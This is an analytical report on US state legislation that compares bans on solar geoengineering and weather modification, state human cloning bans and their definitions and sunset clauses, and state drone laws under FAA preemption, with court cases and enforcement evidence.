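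Hester and Segall count 133 bills to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, introduced in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) puts the number of states at 37. Only three states enacted a ban. The Federation of American Scientists counted 70 bills in 29 states during the 2026 sessions and reported that one became law. It does not name the bill, but Louisiana's amendment on aircraft engines fits the description.

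Most bills fail in any legislature, so these numbers alone are not evidence that lawmakers rejected the idea. Some bills never had much support. *Misguided Proposals to Ban Geoengineering in US States Lose Steam*, by Segall, who co-wrote the permit proposal, reports that colleagues laughed off Minnesota's 2025 bill, which would also have banned "xenobiotic electromagnetism". Segall also reports that Idaho legislators shelved their bill because constituents cared more about the cost of living, and that Alabama's bill failed in the same way.

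Iowa's 2025 bill left committee but never reached a full vote. Legislators tried again in 2026 with a bill to make both cloud seeding and solar geoengineering felonies (Aton, *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*, 2026). New Hampshire's House killed a similar ban in February 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1618 (2026)* (2026).

Arizona came closest to joining the three. Its legislature passed a bill against solar geoengineering that would also have barred local governments and public universities from funding it. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the committee chair had asked witnesses not to talk about chemtrails, but one told legislators that large jets were spraying strontium, aluminium, barium and mercury. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill on 13 March 2026 (Arizona Governor's Office, *Governor Katie Hobbs Legislative Action Update*, 2026), calling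 it "a so-called solution to a non-existent problem".

Winterton's bill passed the Utah Senate in 2025 and stalled in the House. In February 2026 a Senate committee rejected a new version by four votes to two, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers shoot down bill targeting 'chemtrails'*. Winterton had exempted cloud seeding, which Utah uses to increase snowfall, so this time the bill did not threaten the state's water supply. One opponent, Senator Nate Blouin, said the bill did not fit the peer-reviewed science.

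A Wyoming bill would have given the state's environmental department $500,000 and two more employees to identify who was responsible for chemtrails. On 9 February 2026 the House voted 38 to 24 against considering it (Wyoming Public Media, *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward*, 2026). Representative Tom Kelly argued that the country's least populous state would be putting a lot of effort into a global problem for very little result.

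A Wyoming resolution that only asked Congress to act did better, with 33 votes in favour and 29 against, but it failed because it needed two-thirds. Some members were evidently willing to ask for federal action on geoengineering but not to have their own state police it.

Some people in Wyoming also stood to lose from a ban. State water managers told legislators that they expected severe cuts to their supply from the Colorado River, and Grist links this warning to the bill's defeat. Brad Brooks, who runs Cheyenne's water utility, had said that the city might have to manage on half its current supply. Hester and Segall list five states that have considered a ban and run active cloud-seeding programmes: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. None has enacted a ban.

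Wyoming restricted cloud seeding in another way in 2025, when its legislators ended seeding from aircraft and cut off state funding for seeding from the ground. Other Colorado River states were left to pay for most of the ground seeding. The decision stopped existing flights, which none of the three bans is known to have done. Seeding from the ground remained legal, and in February 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to let it continue in two mountain ranges as long as the state did not pay for it.

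## What did state bans on human cloning achieve?

The state bans on human cloning forbid something that nobody appears to have done anywhere, much as Florida made weather modification a felony when hardly anyone had tried it there. About a third of the states passed cloning bans between 1997 and 2010, some with prison terms of up to ten years, and no prosecutor appears to have brought a case under one. The bans probably did little to prevent the birth of a cloned child, which other obstacles already made unlikely. They mattered more to embryo research, which scientists wanted to do.

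To clone an animal, scientists take the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an ordinary body cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. They then stimulate the egg to divide. The resulting embryo has almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. This technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer, or nuclear transfer for short.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a woman's uterus in the hope of producing a child. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and then destroy it to obtain stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of cell. According to Feder's report for Congress, *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2003), legislators and scientists generally agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal but disagreed sharply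 about research cloning.

### From Dolly to Clonaid

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning, but people could still attempt it with private money.

Later that year California became the first state to ban reproductive cloning. The ban was due to expire on 1 January 2003, and the law required a committee to advise legislators before then. Its twelve members, including doctors, lawyers and ethicists, were unpaid except for some travel expenses. They delivered their report in January 2002, eleven days late.

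*Cloning Californians* (Quintero, 2002) summarises the committee's five recommendations. California should ban reproductive cloning with no expiry date. It should allow research cloning but require consent from cell donors, approval by an ethics board and a limit of about 14 days on the embryo's development. It should watch what Congress and other states do, because a federal law might preempt California's. Legislators should define cloning broadly and let a state agency settle the details. They should also set up a permanent panel of experts.

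All twelve members supported all five recommendations. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the members, told a US Senate committee that they had started with very different views and had argued about the text until the day before they delivered it (*Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*, 2002). As a member, he may have been inclined to think well of the process.

Michigan, Rhode Island, Louisiana and Virginia had passed bans on human cloning by the end of 2001. In December 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl. Clonaid was linked to the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created life on Earth, and it never produced any proof. State legislators responded anyway, and by mid-March 2003 they had introduced 47 cloning bills in 21 states, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to Ban Human Cloning Multiply in States* (2003).

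Clonaid was only one reason for this activity. Sonfield's *Not Waiting for Congress to Act* reports that legislators in 15 states had already introduced bills in January 2002, after a company made a disputed claim to have cloned a human embryo. Most of the 2003 bills failed, but Arkansas and North Dakota passed bans that year.

Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, so no federal cloning statute displaced the state laws. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015), a history by opponents of cloning, describes how disagreement about research blocked every attempt. Both parties wanted to outlaw cloning to produce babies, but neither would accept the other's rule on cloning for research. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to outlaw cloning for both purposes, and it did so again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. In 2007 the House rejected a bill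 against reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204.

The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* lists seven states that had banned both kinds of cloning by 2015: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. It lists ten that had banned only reproductive cloning: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island. Rhode Island's ban has since expired, which leaves nine in the second group if no other state has changed its law.

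Other surveys reach different totals because some of the laws are hard to interpret. *Human Cloning Laws* (Nikas and Bordlee 2014) counts Indiana as an eighth state with a full ban. But Indiana's law applies mainly to hospitals and state institutions, so a private laboratory or fertility clinic might be free to clone. Feder could not tell whether Virginia's ban covered research.

### How definitions decided what was illegal

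Some legislators struggled to define cloning. Greely studied the bills that followed Dolly and found several that would have banned the "replication" of a person by growing a cell through the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages. Unless "replication" has a special meaning, that describes ordinary human reproduction. A Florida bill would have banned making a "second genetic duplicate" of a person, so it presumably would have allowed a first duplicate.

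Greely warned the Senate about this in February 2002, but New Jersey put the "replication" wording into its criminal code about two years later. Nikas and Bordlee, who oppose all human cloning, argue that under this definition a scientist could legally grow a cloned fetus almost until birth, because the crime requires a newborn. That reading is extreme, but the text seems to permit it.

Most states avoided this problem by naming a technique, nuclear transfer. But a doctor can also create genetically identical people by dividing an early embryo to produce twins, and could in principle freeze one of the embryos and implant it years later. When Sonfield compared the five existing bans in 2002, only Rhode Island's covered embryo division. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Cloning of human beings prohibited* forbade both using nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy and "dividing a blastocyst,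 zygote, or embryo" to create identical human beings. Canada went further in 2004 and made it a crime to create a human clone "by using any technique".

A law that names a technique can also cover too much. Greely thought California's definition was the best available, but noticed that it might outlaw fertility treatments that use nuclear transfer without copying anyone. In 2025 scientists in Portland, Oregon, reported an early version of such a treatment. They moved the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg with its own nucleus removed and later fertilised the egg with sperm, so each embryo had two genetic parents. The technique is far from ready. Axios' *Scientists turn human skin cells into "functional" eggs* (2025) reports that all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes and only 9 percent of the 82 eggs developed for six days after fertilisation.

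The table shows how the wording of five state laws would apply to embryo splitting and to the Oregon technique, assuming that the doctor intends a pregnancy. No court has ruled on these questions, so the answers are only plausible readings.

| State | What the law forbids | Does it cover embryo splitting? | Does it cover the Oregon technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy, or creating a fetus genetically identical to someone already born | Only if one twin has already been born | Probably |
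| Rhode Island (expired) | Nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy, or splitting an embryo | Yes | Probably |
| Iowa | Asexual reproduction by nuclear transfer, for implantation | No | Probably not, because it uses sperm |
| Illinois and Missouri | Placing anything in a uterus except a human egg fertilised by human sperm | Probably not | Probably not |

California's legislators followed the committee's advice in 2002. They added a broad definition based on genetic identity and let the state health department update the details. But they also kept the old definition based on nuclear transfer, so the problem Greely had pointed out remained. Legislators who define frontier AI models by computing power similarly risk covering the wrong models as the technology changes.

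### Why courts struck down bans on "experimentation"

Broad wording is also risky, because courts can strike down a criminal law if it is unclear what the law forbids. Judges had struck down several older laws on fetal research for this reason. According to Andrews's *Legislators as Lobbyists*, 24 states restricted research on human embryos or fetuses after the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Sonfield thought some of these laws might also apply to research cloning, but Feder thought courts were unlikely to agree.

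Illinois made it a crime to "experiment upon" a fetus unless the experiment was therapeutic for that fetus. Fertility doctors sued because they could not tell whether their ordinary work was legal. The federal District Court for northern Illinois ruled for them in *Lifchez v. Hartigan* in 1990. The law did not define "experiment", and the judge considered four possible meanings, from pure research to any treatment that teaches a doctor something. The bill's sponsor had tried to clarify the term by reading out a dictionary definition, but it covered both tests that demonstrate a known truth and tests of something previously untried.

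The judge's best example was amniocentesis, in which a doctor tests the fluid around a fetus for genetic problems. Under most definitions, it would have counted as an experiment shortly before Illinois first passed its abortion law in 1975, but by 1985 it was so routine that the sponsor said his bill did not affect it. The judge held that a law is too vague if the passage of time alone can make illegal conduct legal. She also relied on *Roe*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but her ruling on vagueness does not depend on that case.

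The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2001) for an Arizona law against experiments on tissue from aborted fetuses. Some of the plaintiffs had Parkinson's disease and wanted transplants of fetal brain tissue. The state argued that doctors could avoid breaking the law by doing no tests on such tissue. The court replied that the law's exceptions allowed some tests but doctors could not tell which. It noted that federal courts had already struck down similar laws in Illinois, Louisiana and Utah.

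Robert Tamis, a fertility doctor and one of the Arizona plaintiffs, had once received grand jury subpoenas over a study of whether a drug crossed the placenta. The state eventually dropped them. None of the cloning bans seems to have come that close to a prosecution.

These rulings do not require states to name a technique. Arizona passed a new ban in 2016 that defined "experimentation", as Nunez-Eddy describes in *Forbes v. Napolitano (2000)*. A state could also define cloning by its result, as California's broader definition does. The Massachusetts ban looks more vulnerable because it forbids "reproductive cloning" without defining it. But a challenge seems unlikely, because nobody in Massachusetts appears to want to clone a child.

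### What happened when the bans expired

According to Cash's *Attack of the Clones*, a federal ethics commission recommended in 1997 that any cloning ban expire after three to five years so that lawmakers would reconsider it. California, Louisiana and Rhode Island, which allowed research cloning, set their bans to expire in 2003. Michigan and Virginia, which Sonfield counted as banning both reproductive and research cloning, made their bans permanent.

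California's sunset clause worked as intended. Legislators received the committee's report almost a year before the ban expired, and in 2002 they replaced the ban with a permanent one. The committee had argued that anyone who wanted to legalise reproductive cloning should have to persuade the legislature, instead of waiting for a ban to run out.

Louisiana's ban expired in July 2003. Legislators did not renew it, even though Clonaid's announcement was only seven months old and legislators elsewhere had just introduced dozens of bills. Perhaps those who opposed research cloning did not want to vote again for a law that allowed it, but this is a guess. Louisiana barred state funding for nuclear transfer in 2008, but as of 2015 it still had no ban on cloning a child.

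Rhode Island renewed its ban in 2002, let it expire in 2010 and reinstated it through the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2013). The ban expired again on 7 July 2017, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sunset clause*, part of the state code, shows no renewal since. *Defending Life* (2021), a survey by the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, also lists Rhode Island as a state that allows cloning to produce children.

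California's main advantage was probably its committee, which, like Illinois's review of its weather law, had to advise legislators before the deadline on whether to renew. An expiry date alone does not guarantee that anyone will review the law. California was less careful about what came next. Its 2002 law created a standing advisory committee but, as the California Legislature's *2018 California Code* (2018) shows, funded it only from existing resources and only if money was available.

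### How the argument became one about embryos and money

People who believe that human life begins with the embryo considered a ban on reproductive cloning alone worse than incomplete, because it allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but left no legal option except to freeze or destroy them. Opponents called such laws "clone-and-kill". Supporters of research cloning thought that possible treatments for many sick people outweighed harm to a small number of early embryos. Greely pointed out that nearly all the arguments against research cloning were arguments against any research that destroys embryos.

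The federal government had settled that older dispute with a compromise. From 1995, Congress refused to fund research that created or destroyed human embryos, but it did not ban it. States could ban the research or fund it themselves. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which put a right to conduct research cloning into the state constitution and committed $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years. In 2007 New Jersey's voters rejected a $450 million plan for stem cell research.

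In 2006, Missouri voters narrowly passed a constitutional amendment, with about 51 percent of the vote, that made it illegal to implant a cloned embryo but protected research cloning. The ballot summary described the amendment as a ban on human cloning, which Nikas and Bordlee call deceptive. The summary was accurate about reproductive cloning, but a voter who wanted to stop all cloning could easily have voted for a measure that protected some of it. Opponents in the legislature then refused to fund the research.

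Iowa also changed sides. In 2007 it replaced its 2002 ban on all human cloning with one that allowed research.

Nobody could yet do the research that these votes were about. Scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, in Oregon, which had no law on cloning. By then researchers had an alternative that needed no eggs or embryos. In 2007 two teams reported reprogramming ordinary human skin cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells.

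Reprogramming probably eased the dispute, because researchers could pursue many of the same treatments without cloning. But the dispute continued. Oklahoma passed a full ban in 2009 and Arizona in 2010, and Minnesota's governor vetoed one in 2011. Some scientists also remained interested in cloned embryos. OHSU, the Oregon university where the 2013 team worked, says stem cells from nuclear transfer may have advantages over reprogrammed ones.

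The funding rules had at least one practical effect. The Oregon team had paid women up to $5,000 for their eggs. California did not allow such payments for research, so its publicly funded laboratories could not use the Oregon cells.

### Did the bans stop anyone?

The best-known court case about a human clone took place in Florida, which had no cloning law. In January 2003, the lawyer Bernard Siegel asked a juvenile court to appoint a guardian for a baby that Clonaid claimed to have cloned. Clonaid's head, Brigitte Boisselier, testified at a hearing broadcast by CNN (2003) that the child was in Israel. Fox News' *Clonaid Chief* reports that the judge dismissed the petition because a child in Israel was outside his jurisdiction. He warned Boisselier that she could not "pursue human cloning with impunity".

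The petition may even have helped Clonaid. Boisselier had promised independent DNA tests, but then said the parents had refused them because they feared losing the baby to a guardian.

Boisselier had also worked on an earlier attempt in West Virginia, another state without a ban. Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator, wanted to clone his son, who had died at ten months. He spent somewhat less than $500,000 on a laboratory in a former high school in Nitro. Workers there fertilised cow eggs and tested whether the boy's DNA was usable, according to WWRN's *Lawyer severs ties with cloning group*, so they were a long way from a human pregnancy.

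In its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998), the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any attempt to create a human being by cloning. Researchers would need its permission, which it did not intend to give while major safety questions remained. In 2001 the FDA inspected Boisselier's laboratory, and she agreed not to attempt human cloning until somebody had determined whether it was legal, as Deseret News reported in *Former W. Va. legislator says he's dropped effort to clone dead son*. Hunt later withdrew his support. The inspection contradicts The New Atlantis's statement that the FDA's letter led to no further action.

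Greely called the FDA's claim of authority questionable, and a federal grand jury in New York was looking into a case meant to test it. Fox News' *FDA to Investigate Clonaid* reports that after Clonaid's announcement, the agency said it would find out whether any of the work had taken place in the United States. Despite its doubtful authority, the FDA had inspectors and did more about the West Virginia laboratory than any state did.

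Boisselier may have worked in West Virginia because Hunt, who was paying for the laboratory, lived there. A defender of the bans could reply that she worked there because other states had made cloning illegal, which is possible, but the first explanation is simpler.

The biggest obstacle to cloning a child was that it would probably have failed. The National Academies' *U.S. Policy-makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) concluded from animal experiments that cloning would endanger the woman, the fetus and the newborn. Greely cited birth defects at ten times the normal rate in cloned mammals, and almost total failure in monkeys and other primates. In 2010 researchers in Oregon reported a cloned monkey fetus with a heartbeat, but it miscarried after 81 days. These problems existed whether or not a state banned cloning. They have since become less severe. In 2018 scientists in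 China announced the first live monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer from body cells.

Medical and scientific groups also unanimously condemned reproductive cloning, and a doctor who tried it could expect to be sued if the child was ill. Greely thought these pressures, together with the FDA's claim, should stop "all but the most reckless physicians". He supported statutory bans as a useful addition but doubted they were essential.

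Funding rules explain less. They discouraged universities that depended on public money, but Hunt and Clonaid used private money. According to California Healthline's *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning*, one member of California's committee similarly doubted that the state had "any leverage" over privately funded laboratories doing research cloning.

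No cloned children appeared in states that banned human cloning, but none appeared in states without a ban either, and those were more than half of the states in 2015. Nor did any appear in Louisiana or Rhode Island after their bans expired. The bans may still have deterred someone, even if there is no evidence of it. A fertility doctor in California risked a fine of $250,000, or twice the profit if that was more, and could lose their licence.

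Oregon is the most informative comparison because, from 2013, it had scientists who could clone human embryos but no state law against implanting them. There is no sign that anyone tried. Something other than a state ban must have been enough to prevent it, most likely the risk of failure, professional norms and the FDA.

The bans could matter more if cloning becomes safer, because the medical case against it would weaken and some doctors might change their minds. But a clinic could then open in a state without a ban. Some legislators are still proposing new bans. *Alabama House Bill HB380* (2025) would make human cloning a felony, and BillTrack50 lists a 2025 New York bill to ban it that went to a health committee in January 2026.

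## How much drone law was left to the states?

Drones, unlike human clones, already existed when states began to legislate about them in earnest in 2013. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also controls the airspace they fly in, so any state drone law might conflict with federal law. The cloning bans had carried little of that risk.

Federal law left the states a good deal of power over drones. A state can decide when its police may use a drone, and it can punish someone who uses one to spy on a neighbour. It cannot set flight safety rules or close the airspace above a whole city. Most of the legal uncertainty concerns state laws that keep drones away from particular places, such as prisons and stadiums.

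### Why states acted in 2013

In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to plan how to "safely accelerate" the integration of civilian drones into the national airspace. The agency did not publish its general rules for small drones until June 2016. In the meantime, state legislators could expect many more drones overhead without knowing what rules would govern them.

State legislators worried mainly about police surveillance. Almost all the early bills required police to get a warrant before using a drone in an investigation, according to the ACLU (2013), a civil liberties group that was campaigning for such laws. Florida's senators moved a bill through several committees in January 2013, before the legislature had formally convened. By early March, Montana's Senate had passed two drone bills and Virginia's legislature had sent two to the governor, the ACLU reported.

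Virginia barred its police from using drones for two years, except in emergencies such as searches for missing people. When the moratorium ended in 2015, legislators replaced it with a milder rule that required warrants. California's temporary cloning ban, by contrast, had led to a permanent one.

Legislators in 43 states proposed drone laws in 2013. Thirteen states passed them, according to the California State Assembly's *Recent State Drone Legislation*, but four of them (Hawaii, Maryland, Nevada and North Dakota) only set aside money for drone programmes. The other nine imposed restrictions, which is probably why the ACLU counted only nine states.

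In 2015, 45 states considered 168 drone bills and 20 states passed 26 laws, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. By 2023, at least 44 states had passed a drone law. The pace has not slowed. By June 2026, 38 states had introduced drone bills and 23 had enacted new laws, according to *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (Klein and Williams, 2026).

### What the states passed

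The early laws went well beyond police warrants. At least seven states restricted drones near critical infrastructure such as power plants, and five restricted them near prisons and jails, according to National Conference of State Legislatures analysts cited by StateScoop. Texas limited photography from drones. Fourteen states set up study groups, which made further laws likely.

Companies that made or flew drones thought the states were going too far. An industry association counted at least six states that had restricted commercial use, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Rush to Regulate Drones Ahead of Federal Guidelines* (2015).

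The industry also objected that states were banning things that were already illegal. UAS Magazine's *Planning for Progress* gives the example of a Wyoming law against using drones to deliver items to prisons, where delivering contraband was already a crime. The objection seems fair for contraband but less convincing for privacy. A small, quiet drone can photograph a back garden from angles nobody on the ground could reach, and older trespass laws may not cover it if it never lands.

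Some states accepted the drone industry's argument for uniform rules, at least within their own borders, and limited what local governments could regulate. In 2015 Maryland barred local governments from regulating drones, hoping to encourage companies to experiment there. The state's association of counties opposed the law and pointed out that the FAA considered local police a necessary partner, according to Conduit Street's *States Adopt Drone Usage Laws, Feds in Midst of Regulatory Process* (2015). Virginia restricted local drone rules in 2018, which the trade news site DRONELIFE called a major win for the state's drone industry.

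### Newton's ordinance, provision by provision

Massachusetts cities could still write their own drone rules, and Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed an ordinance in December 2016. City councillors had first raised the subject in August 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Michael Singer, a doctor and Harvard professor with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four parts of the ordinance in federal court.

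In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young struck down all four challenged provisions of the city's drone ordinance. He rejected Singer's broadest argument, that federal law left no room for any local drone rules, because the FAA had written that state or local law might best address matters such as privacy. He therefore had to compare each provision with federal law.

Newton required drone owners to register with the city clerk. The FAA had said in 2015 that states and cities needed its approval to add their own registration requirements in navigable airspace, and Newton had not asked for it. The city argued that it was filling a gap, since a federal appeals court had recently barred the FAA from registering model aircraft. Young replied that Newton's rule covered all drones, whatever their use or altitude.

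One rule barred anyone from flying a drone below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. Federal rules generally require small drones to stay below 400 feet, so an operator who obeyed both could not fly over private land unless the owner agreed.

Newton also banned flights over city land at any height without permission. Young held that this rule's reach into navigable airspace was enough to invalidate it. Together with the 400-foot rule, it effectively banned drones throughout the city unless the landowner below consented. This defeated Congress's 2012 instruction to bring drones into the national airspace.

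Newton's ordinance required the operator to keep the drone in view. The FAA's rules allowed a second person, called a visual observer, to watch the drone instead, and the agency could waive its own line-of-sight requirement. Newton had therefore banned flights that federal rules allowed. Judge Young compared this to Rhode Island's attempt to regulate drug testing of airline pilots, which an appeals court had struck down in 1989.

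Young treated the line-of-sight rule as conflict preemption, but most of the decisions he cited held that federal law occupies the whole field of aviation safety. On that view, Newton would have lost even if its rule had matched the FAA's.

Singer did not challenge the rest of the ordinance, so it stayed in force. It banned surveillance by drone, intrusion into places where people reasonably expect privacy, and flying in a way that interferes with crewed aircraft. The last of these bans might well have failed too if anyone had challenged it, because it concerns aviation safety. The penalty for breaking any part of the ordinance was $50, after one warning.

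Newton appealed but then asked the court to dismiss its appeal, according to Rupprecht Law's *Michael Singer v. City of Newton*, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Judge Young had told the city it could redraft the four provisions. He did not decide how close to the ground federally controlled airspace begins, a question likely to return in later cases, according to Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling*.

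### Why Texas won

The 2013 Texas law makes it a crime to photograph a person or private land from a drone "with the intent to conduct surveillance". It has at least 21 exemptions, including for police, academic research and pictures taken from below eight feet, but none for journalists. Other provisions ban flights below 400 feet over critical infrastructure, prisons and large sports venues.

A journalist and two press organisations sued. In 2022 a federal district judge ruled that both sets of limits violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process, and barred the defendants from enforcing them. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Don Willett.

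The court accepted that a limit on filming can restrict speech but held that this one was justified. Texas restricted how people take a picture, not what it shows. The same photograph would be legal from a helicopter or a tall ladder. The court also found that the state had a substantial interest in privacy, and that drones are small and silent and can reach places an ordinary snooper cannot. In its view, the flight bans did not involve speech at all.

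The plaintiffs also challenged the flight bans, but not the photography limits, as preempted by federal law. The court disagreed, partly because the FAA had declined to put a preemption clause in its 2016 drone rules. It also relied on a 2023 FAA fact sheet that listed restrictions over certain critical infrastructure among the state laws more likely to survive preemption.

The court overstated the fact sheet's support for Texas. The FAA had written that such restrictions were more likely to be permissible if they applied only at lower altitudes and still let drones pass overhead. Small drones generally may not fly above 400 feet, so the Texas ban leaves them little room except above tall structures. An exemption for commercial operators who follow FAA rules may save the ban, but it seems to have ended for prisons in September 2023.

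Willett also wrote that Texas could not be obstructing national uniformity because the FAA had never pursued it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2015 warning about a "patchwork quilt" of local restrictions. *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, by the law firm Wiley, calls the court's misreading of the 2023 fact sheet "especially problematic" because other courts might repeat it.

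The Newton and Texas decisions can both be right on their facts. Newton closed almost all its airspace to anyone without a landowner's permission, while Texas closed the air above particular sites and exempted many operators. But the two courts disagreed about how much weight to give the federal interest in uniform rules, and a court elsewhere could follow either.

### How the FAA changed its position

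The FAA has issued two fact sheets for state and local governments. Neither is binding, but both courts relied on the agency's guidance. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2015) recommended "consultation" on citywide bans and on laws about altitude and flight paths. Some readers concluded that states could regulate these subjects if they consulted the FAA first.

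The FAA rejected that reading in its *Updated Fact Sheet (2023) on State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft*. It said that it had exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at any altitude, and that it did not contemplate "co-regulation" of either with the states. A state cannot even copy a federal safety rule and enforce it as its own.

The FAA also became more permissive toward state drone laws in some respects. It now accepts purely administrative state registration, as well as limits on flights in the "immediate reaches" of a property if the flights substantially interfere with the owner's use of it.

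| Type of state or local law | FAA's view in 2015 | FAA's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on altitude or flight paths | Consult the FAA first | Preempted if the aim is safety or efficient use of the airspace |
| Ban on flights over a whole city | Consult the FAA first | Very likely preempted, even if the aim is privacy |
| Mandatory safety training or equipment | Likely preempted | Preempted |
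| Drone registration | Needs FAA approval | Allowed if purely administrative |
| Low-altitude limits over parks, schools or some infrastructure | Not addressed separately | More likely allowed if the aim is privacy or security |
| Warrants for police drones, bans on voyeurism | For the states | For the states |

Readers of the 2023 document emphasised different parts of it. *New FAA Fact Sheet Clears the Air on Local Drone Regulation*, also by Wiley, described "robust federal preemption" and a suitably limited role for states. In State Aviation Journal's *Good FAA Update on State and Local Rules for Drone Airspace*, an author was "pleasantly surprised" that the FAA had recognised some state authority over the airspace just above people's land, a position he had advocated for years.

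The change on registration shows how unstable agency guidance can be. Young struck down Newton's registration rule because of one paragraph in the 2015 fact sheet, and six years later the FAA replaced that paragraph with a more lenient one. A city might now be able to keep a simple list of drone owners, although neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has decided the question.

### Where the line falls

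The FAA's test depends on a law's purpose and on how much it restricts flight. Preventing crashes and managing air traffic are federal matters. States can usually pass laws to protect privacy, stop harassment or control the police, as long as drones can still make reasonable use of the airspace. The FAA prefers laws about what people do with a drone to laws about where they fly it, a distinction that Tennessee's attorney general later used to defend his state's weather-modification ban.

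State rules for police drone use are the safest from federal preemption. A warrant requirement controls the state's own officers and has little effect on most private operators. The FAA listed warrant requirements as a state matter in both fact sheets, and in 2023 it added police use of facial recognition to the list.

States have always decided who may enter private land, but they cannot simply extend trespass law to the airspace above it. The FAA gives the example of a bill that would have made drone operators liable for flying below 350 feet over land without the owner's permission. The agency thinks such a law raises preemption problems because, like Newton's rule, it would close most of the airspace drones are allowed to use.

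A good motive is not enough to save a broad law, since Newton said it wanted to protect privacy and still lost. But purpose can decide a closer case, and legislators can choose which purpose to write down. In 2026 Tennessee barred drones from making surveillance flights over schools without an administrator's permission, which is plainly about privacy. It also banned drones above ticketed events or within 400 feet of them. The FAA would consider the event ban a federal matter if its aim was to stop drones falling on the crowd, but Tennessee would have a better argument for it if the aim was to stop an attack or protect privacy.

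Some commercial drone operators have extra protection from state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly preempts state laws related to the prices, routes or services of air carriers, including drone companies with federal authority to provide interstate transport. A state limit that is valid against a hobbyist might therefore be void against a delivery company.

### Who was prosecuted

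Nobody appears to keep a national count of prosecutions under state drone laws. The best evidence comes from the Texas case, in which the parties argued about whether anyone had enforced the 2013 act. The state's Department of Public Safety had given drone operators six warnings and one citation, but none was under the act. In about a decade, neither the department nor its highway patrol had arrested anyone for violating it.

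Hays County had brought one prosecution under the act. The county's lawyer told the court that the defendant had secretly photographed a neighbour. The prosecution ended in a deferred disposition, which usually lets a defendant avoid a conviction by meeting certain conditions. The other 253 Texas counties were not part of the lawsuit, so some of their prosecutors may have used the act without the court hearing about it.

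Journalists changed their behaviour anyway. The Dallas Morning News stopped its photographers from using drones. Joseph Pappalardo, the journalist who sued, stopped taking drone pictures in Texas after one of his bosses told him in 2017 that the company would not pay for his defence. He missed chances to photograph Hurricane Harvey and other stories. Brandon Wade, a freelance photographer, said he was losing thousands of dollars because clients would not give him drone work.

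In 2018 a police officer told a third photographer, Guillermo Calzada, that he had broken the law by photographing an apartment fire from a drone, and would break it again if he published the pictures. She did not give him a citation. He was less cautious than the other two photographers and kept using his drone, but only when no police were around.

After the district court blocked enforcement in 2022, the Dallas Morning News dropped its ban, and Pappalardo and another photographer started using drones for news again. This is much better evidence of deterrence than anything from the cloning bans, because the same people acted differently once the threat was gone. The account comes from the plaintiffs, who had an interest in showing that the law affected them, but lost income makes it more believable. Photographers risked private lawsuits as well as police enforcement, since the act lets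 people sue anyone who photographs them illegally.

The lack of enforcement made the Texas act harder to challenge. The Fifth Circuit held that the heads of the state police agencies were immune from the suit because they had never shown a willingness to enforce the act. The plaintiffs also could not argue that the act was unconstitutionally vague, because none of them faced a credible threat of prosecution. They could bring their free-speech claims against the county prosecutor only because courts relax the usual requirements for suing when a law discourages speech. A vague law could therefore remain law for years without being enforced, while cautious people obey it.

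### New powers to stop drones

In late 2024 people in New Jersey reported thousands of mysterious drones at night. Federal agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars, but the reports drew attention to the states' lack of clear authority to disable drones. Only four federal departments (Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security) had that authority, and a local officer who jammed a drone risked breaking federal law.

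More than 30 governors of states and territories asked Congress to share this power, according to FLYING's *U.S. Governors Request Federal Assistance to Counter Drones*. State legislators also proposed more limits on flying. Route Fifty's *State leaders push laws to bring down drones* (2025) describes a Wisconsin bill that would have banned drones over school property, with a fine of up to $5,000. In Massachusetts, the industry fought six bills that it thought would badly damage commercial operations, according to DRONELIFE's *State Drone Laws*.

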